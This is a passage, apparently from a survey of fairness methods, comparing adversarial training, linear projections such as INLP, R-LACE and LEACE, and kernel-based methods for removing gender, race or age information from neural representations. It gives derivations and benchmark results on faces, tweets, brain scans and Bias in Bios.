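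*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A model trained on balanced data leaked the sensitive attribute about as much as models trained on biased data, although it performed much better on the group with the lowest accuracy. The predictions of Alvi and colleagues' age model are better evidence that imbalance affected it, because they erred in the direction of the training data.

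### A second test on actors' faces

Kim and colleagues start from the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the representation $Z$, the same measure that G-AUDIT uses for utility:

$$I(A;Z)=H(A)-H(A\mid Z)$$

The first term depends only on the data, so reducing the mutual information means raising the second, the uncertainty about gender that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can compute that term directly, so the method uses the attribute classifier's output as an estimate. The full objective for the encoder $h$, final classifier $c$ and attribute classifier $g$ is

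$$\min_{h,\,c}\max_{g}\;L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,H_g-\mu\,L_{\text{attr}}$$

Here $H_g$ is the average uncertainty of the attribute classifier's output, and $L_{\text{attr}}$ is the classifier's prediction error. During the encoder's update, the first penalty pushes the output toward an even split, much like the confusion loss. The second uses gradient reversal to push it toward wrong predictions. The attribute classifier trains only to predict the attribute.

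The researchers cleaned the same collection of actors' photographs by a different procedure and built the same two skewed training sets. They also reran Alvi and colleagues' method. The hardest test was to train on one skewed set and test on the other, where every face contradicts the pattern in the training data:

| Predicts | Training faces | Ordinary training | Alvi and colleagues' method | Kim and colleagues' method |
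|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Young women, older men | 59.9% | 63.7% | 68.0% |
| Gender | Older women, young men | 57.8% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| Age | Young women, older men | 54.3% | 66.8% | 65.3% |
| Age | Older women, young men | 48.9% | 64.2% | 62.2% |

Both methods helped the age models a good deal. But the confusion loss improved the gender models by less than four points in one case and made them half a point worse in the other. On a test set with both patterns, it gained 1.1 and 0.2 points, compared with the 16 and 20 that Alvi and colleagues had reported. The test sets differ because Kim and colleagues did not balance theirs, but that cannot explain such weak results on faces that all contradict the training pattern. The starting network may matter more. Alvi and colleagues used one pretrained on faces, which already had good features for gender, while Kim and colleagues used one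 pretrained on everyday images.

Even the better method left the gender models wrong about a third of the time on the reversed faces. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because age and gender are not independent in faces. A digit's colour has nothing to do with its shape, so removing colour can only help a network recognise digits. But the signs of age differ between men and women, so removing age may also remove information the network needs to recognise gender. They conclude that developers should understand a bias before they remove it.

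### Continuous attributes and correlated tasks

So far the attribute has had a few categories. If it is a number, such as age in years, the obvious attribute classifier is one that estimates the number, with the squared error as its loss. But the encoder can then make the error as large as it likes by shifting every estimate by 1,000 years, which hides nothing. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, replace the squared error with the squared correlation between the true values $b$ and the estimates $\hat b$. Correlation ignores such shifts, and its square always lies between 0 and 1. Their method, BR-Net, solves

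$$\min_{h,\,c}\max_{g}\;L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{corr}^2(b,\hat b)$$

A correlation of zero normally rules out only a straight-line relationship. Adeli and colleagues prove that it rules out more here, because the attribute classifier can search for any function of the representation. Suppose no function of the representation $Z$ correlates with the attribute $B$. One such function is $E[B\mid Z]$, the average value of the attribute given the representation. Its covariance with $B$ equals its own variance, so both are zero and $E[B\mid Z]$ is constant. The representation then contains no information about the attribute's average value, though it may still contain information about its spread. For a binary attribute such as gender, the average is the probability of being a man, which also determines the spread, so the representation contains no information about the attribute at all.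 The proof assumes an attribute classifier that can find any relationship, and a real one may miss some.

Most of the older people among the thousand faces are men, so removing all gender information from the representation would also remove some information about age. To avoid this, Adeli and colleagues train BR-Net's attribute classifier only on people with the same task label, which allows the encoder to keep whatever gender information follows from age itself. If removal succeeds within every label, the predictions satisfy equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

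The researchers tested this on brain scans of 122 people with HIV and 223 without. HIV speeds up brain ageing, and the patients were older on average (51 against 45), so a network could partly diagnose HIV by recognising age. The researchers removed age information from the representation using only the people without HIV. Accuracy averaged over the two groups rose from 71.6% to 74.2%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.808 to 0.809. The squared distance correlation between the representation and age, which is zero only when the two are fully independent, fell from 0.21 to 0.05.

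A second experiment tested gender prediction on 1,253 faces of parliamentarians, with skin shade as the attribute to remove. With one network design, BR-Net raised accuracy from 94.1% to 96.3%, while Kim and colleagues' method raised it to 95.8%. BR-Net also reduced the average gap in true positive rate between shades from 4.3 to 2.0 points. But it reduced the dependence measure only from 0.17 to 0.12, and Kim and colleagues' method increased it to 0.32. Adversarial training can apparently make predictions more even while much of the attribute stays in the representation.

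### What a fresh classifier can recover

Failure of the attribute classifier does not prove that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets to predict either their sentiment or whether they mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to remove the author's race, gender or age. During training, the attribute classifier's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data. They also measured leakage without any removal, both for balanced training data and for data in which the attribute split 80/20 within one task label and 20/80 within the other:

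| Task | Attribute | No removal, balanced data | No removal, unbalanced data | After removal, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% |

The unbalanced data had the same association of 0.6 as the thousand faces, and they increased leakage in every case, though barely for age. The new classifier was trained and tested on balanced data, so it could not score well merely by predicting the task label. Adversarial training reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

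Elazar and Goldberg tried stronger versions of the method. Larger attribute classifiers helped only in some cases, and large values of $\lambda$ made training unstable. Using five attribute classifiers at once reduced the leakage of race from the sentiment network to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its task. On the unbalanced data, leakage was 60.6% with the standard method and 58.6% with five classifiers. New classifiers could also recover the attributes from the data used for adversarial training, so overfitting did not explain the leakage.

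During training, the attribute classifier's accuracy can drop to chance while the representation still contains gender information, probably because the classifier always lags behind the encoder. It learns to detect gender in one form, and then the encoder's next update changes that form. A new classifier trained after the encoder has stopped changing has time to find the information.

The following year, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, questioned what the new classifiers had detected. A classifier with many inputs can exploit correlations that occur only by chance in one sample, such as one between gender and a topic that a few prolific male authors happened to tweet about. The researchers therefore tested the gender and age classifiers on text by other people and on other kinds of text.

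After adversarial removal, the classifiers were still more accurate than chance on tweets from held-out authors in the original collection, at 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On tweets from 100 newly collected authors, accuracy for gender was 52.6%, not significantly better than chance. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, accuracy was mostly close to 50%, although it reached 55.1% for age in blogs. The classifiers for the original network, without adversarial removal, also mostly failed on new data. Barrett and colleagues therefore say that their results do not show whether adversarial removal works, because the original experiment had not established that there was much general information about gender or age to remove.

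The reply weakens the evidence for gender and age, but it does not retest race, where the leakage was largest. Elazar and Goldberg had found that a new classifier could still recover race with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 unseen tweets. But those tweets came from the same collection, and its race labels were partly inferred from the words people used, which makes race unusually easy to predict from text.

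More recent experiments support the original warning. *PASS* (2025) tested several adversarial methods for hiding gender and identity in motion-sensor data. All of them appeared to hide this information from the classifier used in training but leaked considerably more to a new one. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) used gradient reversal to remove gender, age and accent from voice representations. Linear probes for gender and accent became much less accurate, but nonlinear probes still detected some demographic information after strong removal. Developers who use adversarial removal therefore need to test it with new, nonlinear classifiers. Barrett and colleagues' results are a reason to run these tests on new people, and preferably on a second dataset.

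### Recent comparisons with ordinary training

Ordinary training is a stronger competitor than many early papers assumed. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared it with an adversarial method called LAFTR and a dozen others on seven image datasets. They searched for the best settings for every method, including ordinary training, which took more than 10,000 GPU hours in total. The results for LAFTR were mixed:

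| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | LAFTR | Gap between groups, ordinary | Gap between groups, LAFTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair | 86.6 | 86.6 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Facet, visible face | 67.6 | 70.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| HAM10000, malignant skin lesions | 88.4 | 86.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

The scores are accuracy for the first two datasets and AUROC times 100 for the third. The groups are men and women in the first two, and younger and older patients in the third. Across all seven datasets, LAFTR improved results for both groups in three, made both worse in one, and helped the better-off group but made the other worse in three. Random changes to the training images, a standard technique that does not use the attribute, improved results for both groups in all seven.

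Whether a method makes a model fairer can depend on the fairness measure used. On the skin lesion data, LAFTR widened the gap in AUROC but brought the model closer to equalized odds, with a score of 93.3 out of 100 compared with 86.8.

Other comparisons are just as uneven:

- **Chest X-rays.** *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that replacing only a network's final layer with a different type of classifier reduced bias as much as adversarial training and other full retraining methods, or more, at a fraction of the computing cost. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), some adversarially trained networks had small fairness gaps although demographic information was still easy to read from them.
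- **Outlining parts of faces.** Adversarial training made little or no difference in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026). The bias there was in the labels themselves, which removing an attribute from the representation does not correct.
- **Image classification through named concepts.** *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) reports a better result. Adversarial training reduced the leakage of gender for a loss of 0.7% to 1.3% in accuracy, a better trade-off than deleting the concepts that revealed gender.
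- **Age prediction from gene activity in mice.** Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found that adversarial removal of attributes such as tissue type made the average error more consistent across datasets, although another measure of fit showed no such clear pattern.

Adversarial removal also requires retraining the encoder and tuning an extra setting, $\lambda$, and a poor choice of $\lambda$ can reduce performance. In the voice experiments, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the AUROC for speaker verification from 0.83 to 0.78.

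## The case for removing it afterwards with a linear projection

A linear projection avoids the retraining and tuning that adversarial removal requires, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The trained network stays as it is. Developers calculate a matrix $P$ and a vector $b$ from a sample of representations of people whose gender they know, and then replace every representation $z$ with

$$r(z)=Pz+b$$

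The projection takes one matrix multiplication per person, so it works on representations that a hospital stored years ago, or on those from a network whose weights the developer cannot change. Only the sample used for fitting needs gender labels.

A linear projection removes the data's variation along one or more directions. The goal is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the projected representation better than a constant guess. The final classifier in most networks is linear, so the guarantee applies to it too. The difficulty is choosing which directions to remove.

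### A single gender direction

The idea became popular through work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News that used 300 numbers per word. The difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "king" and "queen", but also to that between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". Along the line from "she" to "he", the most extreme occupations were "homemaker" and "nurse" at the "she" end and "maestro" and "skipper" at the "he" end.

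Their method estimates a gender direction $g$, of length 1, from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". It then removes each word's component in that direction:

$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component. A further step places every neutral word equally far from both words in each gendered pair.

The method removes the chosen direction completely, but much of the gender information remains. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. After the removal, they clustered these words into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A nonlinear classifier trained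 on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

Removing one direction hardly changes which words are close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's bias but does not contain all of it.

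### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let trained classifiers find the directions. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations, and call its weights $w$.
2. Remove the direction of $w$ from every representation, so that this classifier gives everybody the same score.
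3. Train a new classifier on the result and remove its direction too. Continue until no new classifier beats the majority-class rate.

The steps combine into a single matrix. On a different word embedding, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, each defined by a gendered word pair, reduced it only to 80.7%.

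To use INLP with a neural network, the researchers apply it to the input of the final classifier and retrain only that classifier. They also modify INLP by training the gender classifier in each round on people from one randomly chosen task class, such as nurses, because a classifier may still recognise gender within one class even when it can't across the whole dataset.

They tested this on tweets, with sentiment as the task and race as the attribute. When each race wrote half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one race wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, INLP reduced the gap in true positive rate between the races from 0.45 to 0.15, but it also lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%.

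Their other test used *Bias in Bios*, now the standard benchmark for these methods. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues built it in 2019 from short biographies on the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The task is to predict the profession. For each profession, researchers compare the share of its women whom the model classifies correctly with the share of its men. The *TPR gap* is the root mean square of these differences over all professions. It is zero if the model recognises women and men equally well in every profession, as equalized odds requires.

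Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to representations of about 393,000 of these biographies from the language model BERT. INLP reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.883 to 0.470. However, INLP used 300 classifiers, and each removed a direction that might also have carried information about professions.

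### Why one direction is enough

INLP needs so many rounds because the direction that best predicts gender is usually not the direction in which men and women differ on average. For example, a representation might have only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. Half of the people are men, and men average 2 higher on $x$ and 1 higher on $y$. The best least-squares predictor of gender divides each difference by the variance, so its weights are proportional to (0.5, 1). After INLP removes that direction, men and women still differ by (1.2, −0.6), and a new classifier can use this difference to predict gender. The second round removes the difference, but it also removes the only remaining dimension, so the representation no longer contains any information.

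Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the best projection directly. Their method, R-LACE, sets up a contest between a linear gender classifier with weights $\theta$ and an orthogonal projection $P$ that may remove only $k$ directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(a_n,\;\theta^{\top}Pz_n\big)$$

Here $a_n$ is a person's gender and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. The contest resembles adversarial training, except that the encoder is frozen and only the projection can change. If the loss is the squared error, there is an exact solution that removes a single direction, the covariance between the representation and gender. In the two-number example, this direction is (2, 1).

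No such formula is known for a logistic classifier. The set of projections is also hard to search, because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages. It alternates between improving the classifier and improving the matrix.

On Bias in Bios, with frozen BERT representations, one direction was enough:

| Method | Accuracy of predicting gender | Accuracy of predicting profession | TPR gap |
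|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Always guessing the more common gender would have been right 53.5% of the time. Both methods hid gender from linear classifiers, but INLP lowered task accuracy by seven points and R-LACE by only 0.3. The researchers also trained BERT on the task with gradient reversal. The attribute classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance during training, yet new classifiers then predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

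Fairness improved less when BERT had been trained on the professions first. R-LACE still reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the TPR gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117.

If the direction to remove is the covariance between the representation and the attribute, developers can calculate it directly, without adversarial training. *Spectral attribute removal* (SAL), by Shun Shao, Yftah Ziser and Shay Cohen, does this with a singular value decomposition of the covariance, which gives several directions if the attribute has several categories. For a binary attribute there is only one, the difference between the two groups' averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes *Mean Projection*, which removes the same direction. On word embeddings, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers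 about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words.

### Equal averages and linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. A representation is linearly guarded for gender exactly when men and women have the same average representation. For a binary attribute $a$, with a share $p$ of men and group averages $m_1$ and $m_0$,

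$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,a)=p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$$

so equal averages and zero covariance are the same condition.

Suppose men and women have the same average representation. A linear classifier that predicts gender then has the same average output for both groups. The usual training losses are convex, so each group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average output. Giving everyone that shared average output would therefore not increase the loss, so no linear classifier has a lower loss than the best constant guess.

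If the averages differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the classifier's weights at the best constant guess is $-\mathrm{Cov}(z,a)$, which is not zero. A small step in the direction of the covariance therefore reduces the loss, so the constant guess is no longer the best linear classifier.

Applying a projection matrix $P$ to the representation changes its covariance with the attribute from $s$ to $Ps$, so $P$ achieves linear guardedness if and only if $Ps=0$.

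### The smallest possible change

Many matrices satisfy $Ps=0$, including one that sets everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least on average. It minimizes

$$E\,\lVert r(z)-z\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ps=0$$

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the representation and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. The best linear predictor of gender is, up to a constant, $t=s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$. Any weighted sum of the 512 numbers has the same covariance with $t$ as with gender, so it is uncorrelated with gender exactly when it is uncorrelated with $t$.

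Each of the 512 numbers is the sum of a multiple of $t$ and a remainder that is uncorrelated with $t$. Its replacement has to be uncorrelated with $t$, so it cannot reproduce any of the first part. The closest it can get to the original number is the remainder itself. LEACE therefore subtracts the multiple of $t$ and keeps the rest:

$$r(z)=z-\frac{s\,s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}s}$$

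The argument applies to each number separately, so the solution stays the same if some of the 512 numbers matter more than others. Belrose and colleagues write the formula in a form that also covers attributes with several categories:

$$r(z)=z-W^{+}P_{WS}\,W(z-\mu),\qquad W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$$

$S$ is the matrix of covariances with all the categories, $P_{WS}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in $WS$, and the plus sign means a pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The formula amounts to three steps. For the two-number example, with both averages set to 0, they are:

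1. **Whiten**, so that every direction has a variance of 1. This changes $(x,\,y)$ to $(0.5x,\,y)$, and the gender direction from (2, 1) to (1, 1).
2. **Project out** the gender direction. The result is $(0.25x-0.5y,\;-0.25x+0.5y)$.
3. **Unwhiten**, which restores the original scale. The result is $(0.5x-y,\;-0.25x+0.5y)$.

Entering the gender difference (2, 1) gives (0, 0), so men and women now have the same average. The orthogonal projection that SAL and Mean Projection use gives $(0.2x-0.4y,\;-0.4x+0.8y)$, which also turns (2, 1) into (0, 0). It changes the data more, however:

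| Method | Gender difference left | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.2, −0.6) | 1.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 5.0 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 0) | 3.4 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | 2.5 |

LEACE and the orthogonal projection both move each person along the direction (2, 1), but by different distances. In the orthogonal projection, the distance depends mainly on $x$, which varies widely for reasons unrelated to gender. In LEACE, $x$ and $y$ influence the distance equally, because men and women differ by one standard deviation on each.

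Developers who know everyone's gender when they use the model can make an even smaller change by shifting each group so that its average matches the common average. In this example, the mean squared change would be 1.25. But many applications have no gender labels at that stage, and LEACE does not need them then.

### Results for LEACE

On Bias in Bios with frozen BERT representations, LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance and was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. The profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the TPR gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the new representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The refitted classifier could probably use differences between men and women in the same profession, because LEACE equalizes the average representations of men and women only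 across the whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant that equalizes these averages within each task label.

A second experiment compared the side effects of LEACE and SAL. The researchers removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of seven language models. They worked from the first layer to the last, because each removal changes what later layers receive. For the smallest LLaMA model, prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

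SAL increased error more than LEACE did in all seven models. Since both methods remove everything a linear classifier could use to identify parts of speech, SAL's extra error probably comes from damage to other information. However, LEACE can lengthen some representations, which an orthogonal projection cannot do, and in a few models the values grew until the network failed. The researchers solved this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection where necessary, which preserves linear guardedness.

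### Preserving the covariance with the task

LEACE makes the smallest overall change, but it takes no account of the task, so the change may fall on exactly the information that the task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version of the paper), also keeps the covariance $q$ between the representation and the task label:

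$$Ps=0\quad\text{and}\quad Pq=q$$

Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE is the one that changes the data least:

$$P=W^{+}V(U^{\top}V)^{-1}U^{\top}W$$

After whitening, the columns of $U$ span all directions orthogonal to the attribute's covariance. The columns of $V$ span the task's covariance and every direction orthogonal to both covariances. No solution exists if the two covariances point in the same direction, because a matrix cannot both remove and preserve that direction.

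In the two-number example, suppose only $x$ is correlated with age, so that $q$ points along (1, 0). LEACE changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.25), which weakens the connection with age and spreads it over both numbers. SPLINCE maps $(x,\,y)$ to $(x-2y,\,0)$, which leaves (1, 0) unchanged and still turns (2, 1) into (0, 0). However, its mean squared change is 5, twice that of LEACE.

Despite this, a retrained linear classifier makes the same predictions with either method. Both LEACE outputs are multiples of $0.5x-y$, and the SPLINCE output $x-2y$ is twice that, so the classifier only has to rescale its weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds for any two projections that remove the same directions, because an invertible linear map connects their outputs. The choice between SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE therefore makes no difference if developers retrain the final classifier without regularization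 (a penalty on large weights).

The choice of projection can matter if practitioners keep the old classifier, whose weights do not adapt, or if they train a new one with regularization, which penalizes the large weights needed to amplify a weakened signal. To test the effect of regularization, the researchers reduced the Bias in Bios task to predicting whether someone is a professor and varied how strongly this was associated with gender. When 90% of the men and 10% of the women in the training data were professors, LEACE preserved 7% of the squared length of $q$ and SAL only 0.1%. As the association grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than both on a balanced test set, overall and for the worst-off group. With very weak regularization the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts.

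On the full dataset, where the link between profession and gender is looser, SPLINCE had no clear advantage over LEACE:

| Method | Accuracy, old classifier | TPR gap, old classifier | Accuracy, retrained | TPR gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 81.3% | 0.142 | 81.6% | 0.142 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 0.133 | 81.5% | 0.129 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 0.121 | 81.6% | 0.131 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 0.124 | 81.6% | 0.133 |

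The TPR gap also fell much less here than in Belrose and colleagues' experiments, so how much fairness improves on this benchmark depends on the set-up.

SPLINCE has a clearer use in language models, where retraining the last layer is often impractical. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping facts about gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a word's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all reduced this factor to between 0.8 and 0.9. The factor for the factual score was originally 15.7, and it fell to 5.9 with SAL and 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE. Preserving a covariance evidently does not keep a model's behaviour the same. In a different task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE performed worse as the researchers applied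 it to more layers.

### Limits of the guarantee

Linear guardedness protects an attribute only against linear classifiers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that INLP, R-LACE, SAL and LEACE are all vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. The projection therefore belongs directly before the final classifier, because nonlinear layers after it could recover the attribute. Even a linear final classifier can leak the attribute if it has several classes and another classifier receives its output probabilities, because converting scores to probabilities is nonlinear.

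The guarantee also applies to the loss that classifiers minimize in training, not to accuracy or AUROC. Suppose that after a projection all women have the value 0, while 90% of men have the value 1 and 10% have −9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives everyone the same score. But someone who predicts "man" for values above 0.5 is right about all of the women and 90% of the men.

Finally, LEACE makes the averages exactly equal only in the data used to fit it. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe trained on the same data will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score doesn't measure how well a probe would do on new people. How much this matters depends on the sample size. In the earlier example of 512 independent numbers, only the first of which differs by gender, a linear probe was right 98% of the time before removal. If developers fit LEACE on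 500 men and 500 women, small errors in the 512 estimated differences tilt the direction that LEACE removes. For normally distributed data, someone with a much larger labelled sample could still train a linear classifier that is right about 75% of the time. If developers instead fit LEACE on 50,000 men and 50,000 women, that figure falls to about 53%.

A larger sample does not help if the new people come from a different population. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that INLP relies on the training and test data having the same distribution. The other methods also estimate their directions from a sample. A projection fitted to photographs of actors may therefore leave a gender difference in the representations of passport photographs.

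## Removal that also holds against nonlinear classifiers

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, with four women at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) and four men at (±3, 0) and (0, ±3). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the squared distance from the origin, $x^2+y^2$, is 1 for every woman and 9 for every man, so a classifier that computes it is always right.

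Nonlinear classifiers can also recover linearly removed attributes from real representations. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word embeddings with a linear method, but a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted it with 97% accuracy.

*Nonlinear guardedness* means that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. The representation must therefore be statistically independent of gender, which means that its whole distribution, not only its average, must be the same for men and women.

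### A measure of any kind of dependence

Covariance misses the rings because it measures only straight-line relationships. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) can detect relationships of any shape. It compares pairs of people and is high if people of the same gender tend to have more similar representations than people of different genders.

The similarity score comes from a *kernel*, a function of two representations. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

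$$k(z,z')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For a sample of $n$ people, let $K$ be the matrix of these scores for every pair, and let $L$ be a matrix with 1 for every pair of the same gender and 0 for every other pair. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the averages, and the trace adds up, over all pairs, the product of the two centred scores.

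If the sample has as many women as men, HSIC simplifies to the average similarity among women plus the average among men, minus twice the average between women and men, all divided by eight. On the rings, with $\sigma^2=2$ and each person's similarity to themselves included, these averages are 0.65, 0.26 and 0.14, so HSIC is 0.08. With an ordinary dot product as the kernel, all three averages are 0. That version of HSIC is twice the squared length of the covariance that LEACE sets to zero.

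The Gaussian kernel is equivalent to a dot product between infinitely many features of each representation, so HSIC with this kernel measures how all of them covary with gender. Over a whole population, this HSIC is zero if and only if the representation and gender are independent. A sample gives only an estimate, which Akbari and colleagues explain is meaningful only for fairly smooth relationships, because a jagged enough function can link any two variables in a finite sample.

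### Adversarial layers for face embeddings

*SensitiveNets* (Morales, Fierrez and colleagues, 2019), an early method for stored face representations, uses adversarial training instead. It leaves a face recognition network unchanged and adds new layers after it. One part of the loss keeps the representations of photographs of the same person close together. The other part is lowest when a gender detector gives every face a 0.9 probability of being male.

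Morales and colleagues trained the layers one at a time and retrained the detector after each. This matters because gender is so redundant in face embeddings that a classifier could identify it accurately from a tenth of the original numbers. The next detector can find information that the previous one missed, and a later layer can then remove it. The method needed at least three layers.

They then trained new classifiers on the result. A neural network's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 58.8% for gender, and from 98.8% to 55.1% for ethnicity in three broad groups, where guessing gives 33%. The system's accuracy in judging whether two photographs show the same person fell only from 98.4% to 95.8%. On CelebA, which they had not used to train the layers, new classifiers still identified gender with 65% to 67% accuracy. A rival method altered the photographs to hide gender, but a classifier could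 still identify it from their embeddings with 99.3% accuracy.

Morales and colleagues also tested the method on skewed data. In their training set, women made up 70% of the faces labelled "attractive" and 30% of the rest. On a balanced test set, an ordinary classifier recognised 92.6% of the women labelled attractive and 62.6% of the men. After removal, the figures were 81.4% and 87.5%, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 6 and now favoured men. Overall accuracy rose from 74.3% to 77.7%.

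The added layers have linear activations, so apart from normalisation they are roughly equivalent to one linear map. No linear map can make the two rings overlap without mapping everyone to a single point.

### Why a kernel protects only against itself

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues applied R-LACE, which trains a projection against a linear classifier, to a kernel's features instead of the original representation. A neural network then maps the result back to an ordinary representation. *kSAL* applies a similar idea to spectral attribute removal.

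This makes the averages of the kernel's features equal, but the groups can still differ in other features. For example, if the kernel's features are the squares and products of $x$ and $y$, erasure in that feature space could move all the women to a squared distance of 5 from the origin, half of the men to 1 and the other half to 9. Both groups then have an average squared distance of 5, so a linear classifier that uses these features can do no better than a constant guess. But the fourth power of the distance is 25 for every woman and 1 or 81 for every man, so a classifier that uses fourth powers can still separate the groups. According to Akbari and colleagues, the kernel approach would guarantee independence only if the kernel's features were approximately normally distributed.

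Experiments on word embeddings support this. When Ravfogel and colleagues tried to predict gender from the erased representations using the same kernel as in the erasure, average accuracy was between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel, compared with over 99% before erasure. With a polynomial kernel, accuracy was 59%, but a polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy. The small neural network reached 97% whichever kernel they had used for the erasure. Combining several kernels did not help.

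Linear erasure did just as well as nonlinear erasure on another test, which measured how much more closely male names than female names were associated with scientific fields as opposed to artistic ones. Every kernel, including the linear one, roughly halved the association.

### Matching spreads, then whole distributions

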